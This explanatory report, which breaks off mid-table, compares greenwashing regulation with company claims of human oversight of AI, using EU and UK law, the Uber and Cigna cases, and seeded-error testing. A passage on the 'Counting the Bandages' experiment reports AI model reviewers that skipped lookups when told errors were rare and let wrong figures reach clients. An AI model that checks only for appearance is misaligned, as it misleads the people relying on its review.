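# ESG ratings, greenwashing and carbon offsets as precedents for corporate claims of human oversight of AI

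## Corporate claims of human oversight of AI and the record of sustainability disclosure

Human oversight of AI means that a person can understand, question and overturn what an AI system decides or does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies promise it voluntarily in annual reports, published AI principles and web pages. An oversight disclosure is a company's public statement about who oversees its AI, how, and with what result. Outsiders can seldom check these disclosures, because the records that would confirm or refute them (staffing, review logs, error rates) stay inside the company. When a company overstates what its AI does or how well it governs that AI, critics call it AI washing.

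That term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a company, product or fund look environmentally better than the evidence supports. Companies have published claims about their environmental and social conduct for more than two decades, and investors, regulators and campaigners have built ratings, reporting rules, fund labels and audits to make those claims trustworthy. Researchers have measured how well many of these tools worked, and their findings are the closest thing to a track record for anyone who must design or judge a disclosure about human oversight of AI.

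### What companies disclose about human oversight

The broadest count of such statements comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, a free and voluntary survey that the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the corporate foundation of the information company Thomson Reuters, launched in 2024 with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The first full results, in Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. About 40% of them report that a board or committee oversees AI. Only 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Other measures show the same slope from general arrangements down to working controls:

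| What the company publicly reports | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource dedicated to AI governance | 31% |
| A way to trace an AI system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

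The Foundation built the dataset from each company's public documents: annual reports, sustainability reports, governance and AI web pages, and privacy and security policies. A large language model then used those documents to fill in the survey's answer fields. It was instructed to answer only where a document contained explicit evidence. Anything that required inference went into a separate notes field, and the company's answer was recorded as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. The Foundation also invited companies to correct and extend their entries, but it thanks only 14 for actively sharing their practices in the first year, so the percentages are based almost entirely on public documents.

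This method cannot distinguish a company that has no human reviewers from one that has them but never mentions it. The remaining 87.6% includes both, along with companies that openly state they have no such policy. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO acknowledge that a lack of public disclosure "does not confirm inaction". In the full results, 72% of companies do not *report* any assessment of their AI's impact. But when Katie Fowler, the Foundation's director of responsible business, summarised the results for a wider audience in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026), she wrote that 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments". Anyone who scores companies from their documents can make the same mistake, which hurts companies that do the work but publish nothing about it.

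The 12.4% figure can also overstate human oversight, which matters at least as much, because it counts companies that report a policy, whether or not anyone follows it. In an earlier batch of 1,000 companies, 76% of those with an AI strategy reported management-level oversight, while 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required employees to acknowledge them, according to *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026). Staff who have never seen a policy are unlikely to be carrying it out. Outside checks are rarer still. About 9% of the 2,972 companies state that they have controls against bias, and 2% of that group, or about five companies, name a third-party audit as the control. The initiative's case studies include the software company SAP, which keeps final judgement with employees when it uses AI internally, but the publishers warn readers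 not to take the case studies as independently verified.

The headline figures have two further limitations. First, the sample is not random. The Foundation weighted sectors by the risk that AI poses to workers and human rights, picked the largest companies within each, balanced developed against emerging markets, and added companies that investors nominated. Larger companies disclose more. Of those worth $50 billion or more, 16.4% report an independent AI ethics resource, against 6% of the smallest, so the 12.4% figure is probably higher than the share among companies in general. Second, the accuracy of the coding is unknown. The Foundation and UNESCO published the share of the sample that analysts checked but not how many mistakes they found, so readers cannot tell how much the human review achieved, and they have the same problem with the companies in the dataset. The published text contains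 at least one error, giving the share of companies that follow a formal AI governance framework as 28.7% in one place and 13% in others. The surrounding text fits the lower number.

The figures do suggest that many large companies say publicly who leads their AI governance, but few say that a human oversees the systems themselves.

### Four instruments of sustainability disclosure

Sustainability claims reach the public through several channels, and the money flows differently in each.

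An ESG rating is a score for a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. A rating agency assembles it from company reports, news coverage, government data and its own estimates, and expresses it as a letter or number. Investors usually pay for the ratings by subscription, although some agencies charge the companies they rate. Fund managers, pension funds and the firms that compile stock indices rely on the ratings to choose among thousands of companies they have no time to study one by one.

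A sustainability report is a company's own account of its emissions, energy use, workplace injuries, suppliers and similar matters, normally published once a year. Companies began publishing these reports voluntarily, and the European Union and some other jurisdictions have since made them compulsory for certain large firms. The company pays for the writing and also for an auditor if it wants or needs an outside check. Investors, regulators, journalists and campaigners read the reports. Rating agencies read them too, so an overstatement in a report can distort the company's score.

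A sustainable fund pools savers' money and invests it partly on environmental or social grounds. Its manager may exclude coal and weapons, favour companies with high ESG ratings, or aim for a measurable result such as lower emissions. Savers pay an annual fee, a small percentage of what they have invested. They and their advisers rely on the fund's name, label and prospectus, since few people read through a list of several hundred holdings.

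A carbon credit is a tradable certificate stating that someone avoided or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. A developer who protects a forest, for example, estimates the emissions that would have occurred without the project (the baseline), subtracts those that did occur, and claims the difference. The developer hires an auditor to check the calculation and pays a registry to issue the credits. The credits become carbon offsets when a company buys them and uses them to cancel its own emissions. The company relies on the credits being accurate, and so does any customer who chooses a "carbon neutral" flight or parcel because of them.

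All four exist because people cannot see what they care about in the product they buy. *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) gives the example of supermarket fruit and vegetables. A shopper cannot tell from the produce whether growing it polluted a river or exploited workers. A label is meant to provide that information, and its value depends on how accurately it reflects what happened on the farm. Wijen found the research on voluntary sustainability standards inconclusive. Some studies reported a positive impact, others a modest one, and others no correlation or a negative one.

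### Decoupling

A disclosure lacks substance when it meets the formal requirements but the conduct it describes is absent or unchanged. Sociologists explain this through the idea of decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal structure from its daily work.

The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Researchers had long observed that organisations do not run the way their charts and rule books describe, yet organisations kept adding charts and rules. Meyer and Rowan proposed that many of these structures serve to make an organisation look properly run rather than to coordinate its work. Society comes to expect features such as a personnel department or a safety programme, and an organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve anything. But general rules fit particular tasks badly and cost money to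 follow, so the organisation keeps the structure for show and lets staff do the work as each task requires.

To keep the two apart, managers state goals as categories of activity instead of results, and data on results disappear from view. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and schools produce students rather than learning. Inspection threatens such an organisation, so it keeps inspection rare or turns it into a ritual. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because that is easier and more stable than looking inside the organisation.

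Companies can separate policy from practice without lying. Meyer and Rowan held that the confidence people show in ceremonial structures is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often make things work behind the scenes. They illustrated this theoretical argument with examples but did not measure it. Later fieldwork supports their point about motive. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Asking whether management is sincere is therefore of little use in judging claims of human oversight.

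Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. They argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential form, as outside pressure for accountability pushed organisations to do what they had promised. They also described how it makes internal structures more complex, leads to endless reform, and diverts resources from the organisation's core goals.

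Closing one kind of gap can widen the other. Wijen calls a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what organisations do, tracing causes and measuring results. Opacity makes cheating easy, so the designers of a standard respond with concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives. Such rigid rules suit complicated and varied situations poorly, and they leave the people who follow them little room to pursue the goal itself. Wijen concludes that no standard in a highly opaque field can fully achieve its goals, though designers can reduce the trade-off by getting adopters to take on the goal as their own and by allowing different rules for different settings. Wijen's argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of the trade-off's size.

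### The insurer's sentence

A hypothetical insurer illustrates these gaps in an oversight disclosure. Its AI system reads incoming claims and recommends denying 100,000 a year. The company states publicly that "a human reviews every decision".

Over 250 working days, 100,000 denials come to 400 a day. One employee who spends a minute on each file can review a day's denials in six hours and forty minutes. At half an hour per file, the same 400 files take 200 hours, or about 29 people working seven hours each. The statement that a person reviews every denial would be true in both cases.

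If reviewers instead approve denials in batches on busy days without opening them, that is policy–practice decoupling, and an inspector with access to the company's computer logs could detect it. If a trained reviewer reads every file but agrees with the AI almost every time, including when the AI is wrong, that is means–ends decoupling. The logs would show perfect compliance, but wrongly refused policyholders would be scarcely better off than with no reviewer, and they would receive the same letter in every case. A regulator who responded to the batch approvals by requiring ten minutes and a signed checklist for each file might produce this second outcome, with reviewers attending to the checklist instead of the claim.

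A regulator, investor, auditor or customer judging a company's claim of human oversight needs answers to a series of questions. The order matters because an auditor cannot confirm a statement that no evidence could contradict, and a company can be fined for a false claim only if someone can show that it is false.

1. Does the wording commit the insurer to anything specific enough to prove false? "Reviews" might mean a glance or a full reassessment.
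2. What share of the AI's wrong denials do the reviewers catch?
3. How many wrong denials would have gone out without the reviewers, and how does anyone know?
4. If a rating agency turned the insurer's oversight into a score, would a second agency arrive at a similar one?
5. If a regulator created an official class of "human-reviewed" products, what would insurers do to qualify for it?
6. Which facts about its claims handling has the insurer left vague or omitted from its published reports?
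7. Who checked the claim, and did the insurer choose and pay the checker?
8. What arrangement would give the checker a reason to report bad news?
9. Do the audits that AI companies undergo today meet that standard?
10. What does the insurer stand to lose if the sentence turns out to be false, and who can bring the case?
11. Once disclosure becomes compulsory, do insurers handle claims differently or only describe them differently?
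12. Where does a claims department resemble a forest project or an investment fund closely enough for the sustainability evidence to apply?

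## Wording a claim so that it can be proved false

The European Commission examined 150 environmental claims in 2020 and judged just over half of them vague, misleading or unfounded. About 40% had no supporting evidence, according to Mondaq's *Are You Ready To Empower Consumers For The Green Transition?*. Nobody can disprove that a shampoo is "kind to nature", because the phrase contains no fact to check. The same is true of "responsible AI with human oversight". Lawmakers and regulators in the EU and the UK have since tried several ways to make companies write claims that evidence could disprove.

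### The EU's ban on vague claims

Misleading green claims were already illegal in the EU, but regulators normally had to show that a claim was likely to change an average consumer's decision. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) removed that requirement for several practices by blacklisting them as unfair in all circumstances. The bans have applied since 27 September 2026. Member states must set maximum fines of at least 4% of a company's turnover, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Blacklisted In Brussels* (2026).

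The directive bans generic claims, such as "green" or "eco-friendly", unless the company can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". Such a claim is generic if it has no clear and prominent explanation on the same medium, such as the same package or web page. To demonstrate excellent performance, the company must meet the standard of the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national equivalent, or reach the top grade under another EU law, such as class A on an energy label. The directive gives "climate-friendly packaging" as an example of a generic claim and contrasts it with a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging comes from renewable sources. An inspector could check the second statement against the factory's energy contracts. That statement might still be false, and the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) notes that whether a specific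 claim is acceptable still depends on its presentation and the evidence behind it.

A second ban stops companies from making a claim about a whole product or business when it is true of only a part. A company cannot advertise a product as "made with recycled material" if only the packaging is recycled.

Companies also may not call a product climate neutral on the basis of carbon offsets. An airline that pays for reforestation cannot describe a flight as neutral, although it may advertise the payment. The directive bans such claims because paying for emission cuts elsewhere is not equivalent to cutting a product's own emissions. Many credits have also overstated the cuts. The ban covers only products, so a claim that a whole company is neutral through offsets still falls under the older case-by-case test.

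Sustainability labels are now also illegal unless a public authority created them or they are based on a certification scheme with published requirements, open to any company that meets them. A company may own the scheme behind its own label, but a legally separate third party must monitor compliance.

Promises about the future are judged case by case instead of being banned outright. A company that promises climate neutrality by a certain date needs a public, detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. The directive does not define "regularly", but the Commission suggests a review every year or two.

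These rules cover what companies tell consumers. They normally do not cover a sustainability report written for investors, unless the company reuses its contents in advertising. An oversight rule copied from this directive would therefore not cover many of the statements companies make about AI in their annual reports.

The bans are too recent to have much of an enforcement record. By late October 2026, according to Slaughter and May, 21 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of national laws implementing the bans. Mondaq's *Greenwashing* reported that France still had no such law.

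### Approval before publication

The Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, in March 2023. It would have required companies to substantiate their environmental claims to common standards and have a third party verify them. The proposal stalled just before the end of negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the Commission announced on 20 June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The third round of talks between Parliament and member states, due three days later, never took place.

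The day before the announcement, three political groups on the centre-right and right had written to the Commission asking it to withdraw the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces that it intends to withdraw its proposal*. DNV's *Green Claims Directive withdrawn* reports that critics objected to the administrative burden and to having claims approved in advance. DNV is a certification company and would have been well placed to sell such verification. Another dispute concerned microenterprises, the smallest firms. The trade news site ESG Dive reported that Sandro Gozi, one of Parliament's negotiators, replied that Parliament had already agreed to exempt them, and that his colleague Tiemo Wölken called the withdrawal politically motivated.

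The Commission never completed the withdrawal. Its work programme for 2026 listed the proposal as pending, and in July Ballero (2026), in *Need to Know*, described it as stuck, with no clear timeline, in the Council, where the member states' governments meet. No company ever had to comply with the proposal, so its fate is evidence about the politics of prior approval but offers very little evidence of how well prior approval works.

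The EU now bans unfounded claims but gives companies no common method for proving sound ones. Gros (2026) pointed out this gap in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, before the bans took effect.

### How British regulators read a claim

British law has no list of banned green phrases. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published its Green Claims Code in 2021. The code asks companies to make claims that are truthful, clear, complete and supported by evidence, and that compare products fairly and consider a product's whole life cycle.

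The CMA's best-known case under the code concerned the fashion retailers ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda. In March 2024 they signed undertakings (formal commitments about future conduct) to replace unexplained words like "eco" and "sustainable" with specific ones like "organic" and "recycled", to publish the criteria for including clothes in a green range, and to leave out any garment that did not meet them. The CMA made no finding that the three had broken the law, and at the time it had no power to fine them itself.

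Since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine a company £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *UK Competition And Market Authority Provides New Green Marketing Guidance*. It issued its first two fines in April and June 2026, to the AA, which runs driving schools, and the retailer Marks Electrical. Both concerned pricing, according to Mondaq's *CMA Enforcement Gathers Pace With Second DMCC Act Consumer Infringement Decision*. By October the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), the CMA's own account of this work, discusses cases about prices, customer reviews and subscriptions but none about environmental claims.

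Most of the recent decisions on the wording of green claims come from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, which can make a company withdraw or change an advertisement. In *Adidas UK Ltd* (2026), the ASA ruled against an advertisement that said "Recycled Running Shoes" and then invited consumers to see the "Recycled Shoe Range". Adidas argued that consumers would expect shoes containing some recycled material. The ASA thought they would expect every shoe in the range to be 100% recycled. Adidas had no separate recycled range and could not show that its shoes with recycled content met that standard.

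The clothing retailer Superdry had more evidence, but the ASA still ruled against its advertisement, which offered "Sustainable Style" and "a wardrobe that combines style and sustainability". Superdry produced independent certificates for some products and a figure showing that 64% of its items contained a sustainably sourced material. The ASA held in *Supergroup Internet Ltd* (2025) that consumers would take the words to mean that none of the company's products harmed the environment at any point from manufacture to disposal, a claim that certificates about fabric could not support.

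In both rulings the ASA first decided what an ordinary reader would understand, regardless of what the company had meant, and then asked for evidence of exactly that. The invented insurer's computer logs might show that an employee clicked "approve" on each denial, but a policyholder who reads that "a human reviews every decision" will probably imagine someone considering the case. The logs would not show that anyone did, so the claim would be unsupported.

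Since 31 May 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority has required every financial firm it authorises to keep its sustainability claims fair, clear, not misleading and consistent with the product's characteristics. This anti-greenwashing rule would cover an insurer's claim that a policy is "green", but a claim about who reviews the insurer's denials would more naturally fall under the regulator's older, general requirement that firms communicate fairly and clearly.

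### Banning words, requiring evidence or approving claims in advance

These precedents give the author of an AI oversight rule three options, and each has a cost.

A ban on unexplained phrases is easy to enforce, because an official can often decide the case by reading the advertisement. The EU can be strict about "green" partly because companies can earn the right to use the word through the Ecolabel. Human oversight of AI has no comparable official award, so every company, however good its oversight, would have to explain the phrase each time it used it, which seems a small burden. The greater weakness is that the ban doesn't cover claims that are specific but deliberately false.

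A duty to hold evidence addresses claims that are precise but false, and it requires little more than record-keeping from an honest company, but somebody has to ask for the records. The CMA has had its stronger powers since April 2025 and has used them on other problems first. Enforcement also comes late. The ASA's *Nike Retail BV* (2025) found an advertisement for "sustainable materials" misleading in December 2025, after Nike had withdrawn it in June.

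Approving claims in advance would catch false ones before anyone relied on them. But every company, including the honest ones, would have to pay for approval, and the result would depend on verifiers whom the companies might choose and pay. Advance approval is also harder to apply to AI than to a cotton shirt, because an insurer may replace its model or change its reviewers' workload several times a year, and a claim approved in January could be false by June.

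A ban on unexplained phrases and a duty to hold evidence together look like the best starting point for regulating claims about human oversight. Outside checks could be compulsory for labels and for promises about the future, roughly as they are under EU law on green claims. Companies should also be responsible for claims they repeat from their suppliers. Under CMA guidance from January 2026, a retailer that repeats a manufacturer's misleading green claim can be liable along with the manufacturer. An insurer that copies "human-in-the-loop" from its AI vendor's brochure is in much the same position.

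### Whether strict rules make companies say nothing

A common objection to strict rules is that companies will stop talking about their good conduct for fear of penalties, a practice known as greenhushing. Evidence suggests that companies do keep quiet. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2017) compared sustainability audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites, which mentioned only 30% of the sustainable practices the auditors had recorded. South Pole, which sells carbon credits and climate advice, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022. Nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum.

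Neither result shows that strict rules caused the silence. The tourism study attributed it largely to what owners thought their guests wanted to hear, and both studies predate the EU's bans by years. Better evidence may come from comparing the websites of similar companies in countries that put the new directive into national law on time and in countries that did not.

Regulators want companies to stop making some claims. *What The CMA's Latest Green Claims Guidance Means For Businesses* (Werneck, 2026) summarises the CMA's advice as to reword or drop any claim that the company cannot prove. Consumers lose nothing when "eco-friendly" disappears from a bottle, but they do lose something when a company withholds a true and specific figure because it looks unflattering. This is a real risk for AI, where few large companies report a human oversight policy at all. If an insurer is punished for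 admitting that its reviewers miss a third of the AI's errors, its competitors will learn to publish nothing. A regulator can reduce that risk by acting against false and vague statements but not accurate bad news, or by requiring every insurer to publish the same figures.

### Rewriting the insurer's sentence

The EU's new bans apply only to environmental claims, so a court would not use them against the insurer. General EU consumer law could still apply, because it prohibits companies, including those in financial services, from misrepresenting how they handle complaints or the results of checks on a product. The green-claims tests are nevertheless useful for drafting, and most of the insurer's possible wordings fail at least one.

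| Possible wording | What the green-claims tests would make of it |
|---|---|
| "Responsible AI with human oversight" | Fails. It is generic, with no explanation beside it. |
| A "Human-Reviewed" badge of the insurer's own design | Fails without a certification scheme and a separate monitor. |
| "By 2028 a human will review every denial" | Fails without a public plan, resources and independent checks. |
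| "A human reviews every decision" | Fails if the AI's approvals go out unreviewed, because it claims for the whole what is true of a part. |
| "A claims handler reviews every denial our AI proposes" | Passes only if the evidence shows a real review of all 100,000 denials. |

The last version names the decisions covered but leaves "reviews" undefined. A fuller statement, with invented figures, might read:

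> In 2026 our AI proposed 100,000 denials of home and motor claims. Before we sent each one, a trained claims handler opened the customer's full file. Handlers spent an average of 12 minutes on each file and could overturn the denial without a manager's approval. In a test, they caught 130 of 200 wrong denials we had placed among their files. Nobody reviews the claims our AI approves. We keep the review logs and test results for six years and will give them to our regulator on request.

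Outsiders could disprove almost any sentence in the insurer's statement if it were false. Reviewing 400 denials a day at 12 minutes each takes 80 hours, or between 11 and 12 people working seven hours each. If a former employee reveals that the department has four handlers, they can have spent only about four minutes per file, and the claim is false. The words "full file" matter because a handler who sees only the AI's summary cannot notice what the summary left out. Internal messages telling handlers to keep overturned denials below a quota would contradict the statement about their authority.

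The handlers missed 70 of the 200 wrong denials in the test. This result is the least flattering part of the claim, but it is the only part that shows a policyholder how much protection the review gives. The number of denials that handlers overturned would be a poor substitute, because a low number could mean either that the AI is usually right or that the handlers seldom disagree with it.

A statement this long will not fit on a billboard. Nike raised a similar objection, citing limits of 30 characters for the headline and 90 for the text, but the ASA replied that there had been room to explain. The European Commission is stricter and says that a company without space to specify a claim should generally not make it.

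## Measuring whether human reviewers catch errors

In its rewritten statement, the invented insurer reported that its handlers caught 130 of 200 planted errors. European law does not require such a figure. Its two main provisions on human oversight describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but neither sets the share of errors a reviewer must catch.

### The legal tests of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the 2026 amendments, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also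 be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation.

Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed many of the high-risk duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

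Inspectors will then have to decide whether a company's oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that there are still no clear standards for judging this, or for judging whether an overseer recognises automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act's focus on developers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, an insurer could buy software whose manual warns about automation bias and still give each claims handler 400 files a day.

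The older provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could try to escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities therefore wrote in their guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

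The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023, in cases brought by London drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and claimed that a risk team in Cracow had investigated each case by hand after software flagged it. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary reports that Uber failed to show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of drivers the team had spoken to before making a deactivation permanent. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, also records that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The Ola drivers had made a similar request, which WageIndicator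 says included questions about a "fraud probability score", and the court largely granted that too.

Uber lost for want of evidence. Its investigators in Cracow may have been careful, but the company produced nothing that showed what they did.

The same rulings give companies a reason to overstate human involvement. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the cases, notes that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made solely by automated means. A company that can show meaningful human involvement therefore does not owe the person an explanation of the algorithm under that provision, even if the algorithm largely determined the decision. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš prefers that interpretation.

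### Reviewers who are present but change little

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies assume.

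Human reviewers make mistakes both when they accept an algorithm's output and when they override it. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, typically by detaining people whom the algorithm recommended for release. They have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Frequent overrides therefore do not prove that oversight is good.

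Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Green's evidence is mostly about government decisions and predates today's AI systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that much of the newer work either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. None of this research can show what share of errors reviewers catch in a particular claims department.

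The best-documented case from insurance is the PxDx system at Cigna, an American health insurer. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023, using internal records and interviews with former employees. The software compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's approved list, the software marks the claim for denial, and a company doctor signs off. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

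Cigna rejected the report as full of errors. It said PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines, and runs only after the patient has received care. Cigna described the software as simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or AI, and said medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match. Cigna did not say in its reply how long these reviews take. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for judging the review.

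Policyholders sued Cigna, partly because their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. According to Courthouse News, he held that it conflicts with the plan's plain language to say a director who merely "pushes the button" has fulfilled that promise. At that stage a judge largely takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so this was not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) refers to a trial date of 30 November 2027.

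Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about Cigna's PxDx system. A Cigna medical officer declared that the system had never handled their cases, and they had no evidence to the contrary (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A customer who receives a denial letter usually cannot tell how the insurer reached the decision.

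### What separates useful review from approval

Some reviewers do catch an algorithm's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, and child welfare staff use the score to help decide which families to investigate. Green cites a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The staff had information that did not come from the algorithm, including the call that reported the family. This is a more likely explanation for their success than the full discretion the county gave its supervisors, because judges also have discretion and often use it badly.

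Recent experiments suggest why reviewers often fail to use such information. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges could see the output of an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, correct. It concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is difficult. Claims handlers are in the same position, because most of the denials they review are probably right.

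*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how a reviewer's expectations affect checking. The reviewers were AI models, so the percentages do not carry over to people, but the experiment shows how expecting few errors can lead a reviewer to check less. Each reviewer checked a brief before it went to a client, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. About 12 of those 40 briefs contained an error, so the reviewers missed roughly three quarters of the errors.

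Across all versions of the experiment, the reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where they looked up a line that exposed it. The 16 errors they missed were all in reviews where they never looked at such a line. An insurer that tells its handlers the AI is 99% accurate may therefore be discouraging them from opening the file.

In the experiment, skipping the checks also saved 21 minutes per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work, assuming that each missed error created 600 minutes of work. In a claims department, the insurer saves the handler's time, while the policyholder bears much of the cost of a missed error.

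### Five ways to measure the review

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing, because automation bias, workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. Companies could report at least five measures of how well that control works.

| Measure | What it shows | How a company could satisfy it without real oversight |
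|---|---|---|
| Named reviewer | Who is responsible | Appoint someone with no time or no authority |
| Time per case | Whether there was time to read the file | Leave files open on the screen |
| Override rate | How often reviewers and the AI disagree | Set a quota and reverse a few cheap denials |
| Seeded-error detection | What share of known mistakes reviewers catch | Plant obvious mistakes or warn the reviewers |
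| Outcomes on appeal | Which mistakes survived the review, among people who appealed | Make appeals slow, or pay quickly before anyone rules |

A name shows the least. Uber could point to an entire team.

Time per case is useful mainly for disproving a claim of human review. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for a real review, but handlers can spend 12 minutes on a file without reviewing it properly. An average can also hide unopened files, since handlers who spend 24 minutes on half the files and never open the rest still average 12 minutes. The insurer should publish the share of files on which handlers spent less than, say, two minutes.

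Appeals reveal mistakes that had real consequences, but few people appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would contest a PxDx denial. People who do appeal are probably not typical, because appealing takes persistence and some knowledge of the system.

The outcome also depends on who decides the appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Both reviewers had referred to his records, so consulting them was not enough to catch the error. One case is weak evidence, but an insurer that publishes appeal results should report external decisions separately from its own.

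### Two insurers with the same override rate

A seeded-error test places cases with known mistakes among real ones to see what share the reviewers catch. Suppose two insurers each have an AI that proposes 100,000 denials a year, and both report that their reviewers overturn 500 of them, or 0.5%. Each review team then receives 200 seeded denials of claims that should have been paid. Insurer A's team catches 150 of them (75%), while Insurer B's catches 30 (15%).

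Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. For a share *p* from *n* cases, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Insurer B this gives 0.15 ± 0.05, or roughly 10 to 20%. For Insurer A it gives roughly 69 to 81%.

The override rate conceals this difference because it combines three unknown quantities. Let *e* be the share of the AI's proposed denials that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong denials that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct denials that they overturn by mistake. Then

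override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Many combinations produce 0.5%. The two insurers might have AI systems of different quality and reviewers who never overturn a correct denial (*f* = 0). Or they might have equally good AI systems that each make 500 wrong denials, and reviewers who overturn some correct denials as well as wrong ones.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong denials caught | 75% | 15% |
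| **If reviewers never overturn a correct denial** | | |
| Wrong denials the AI proposed | 667 | 3,333 |
| Wrong denials overturned | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong denials sent to customers | 167 | 2,833 |
| **If each AI proposed 500 wrong denials** | | |
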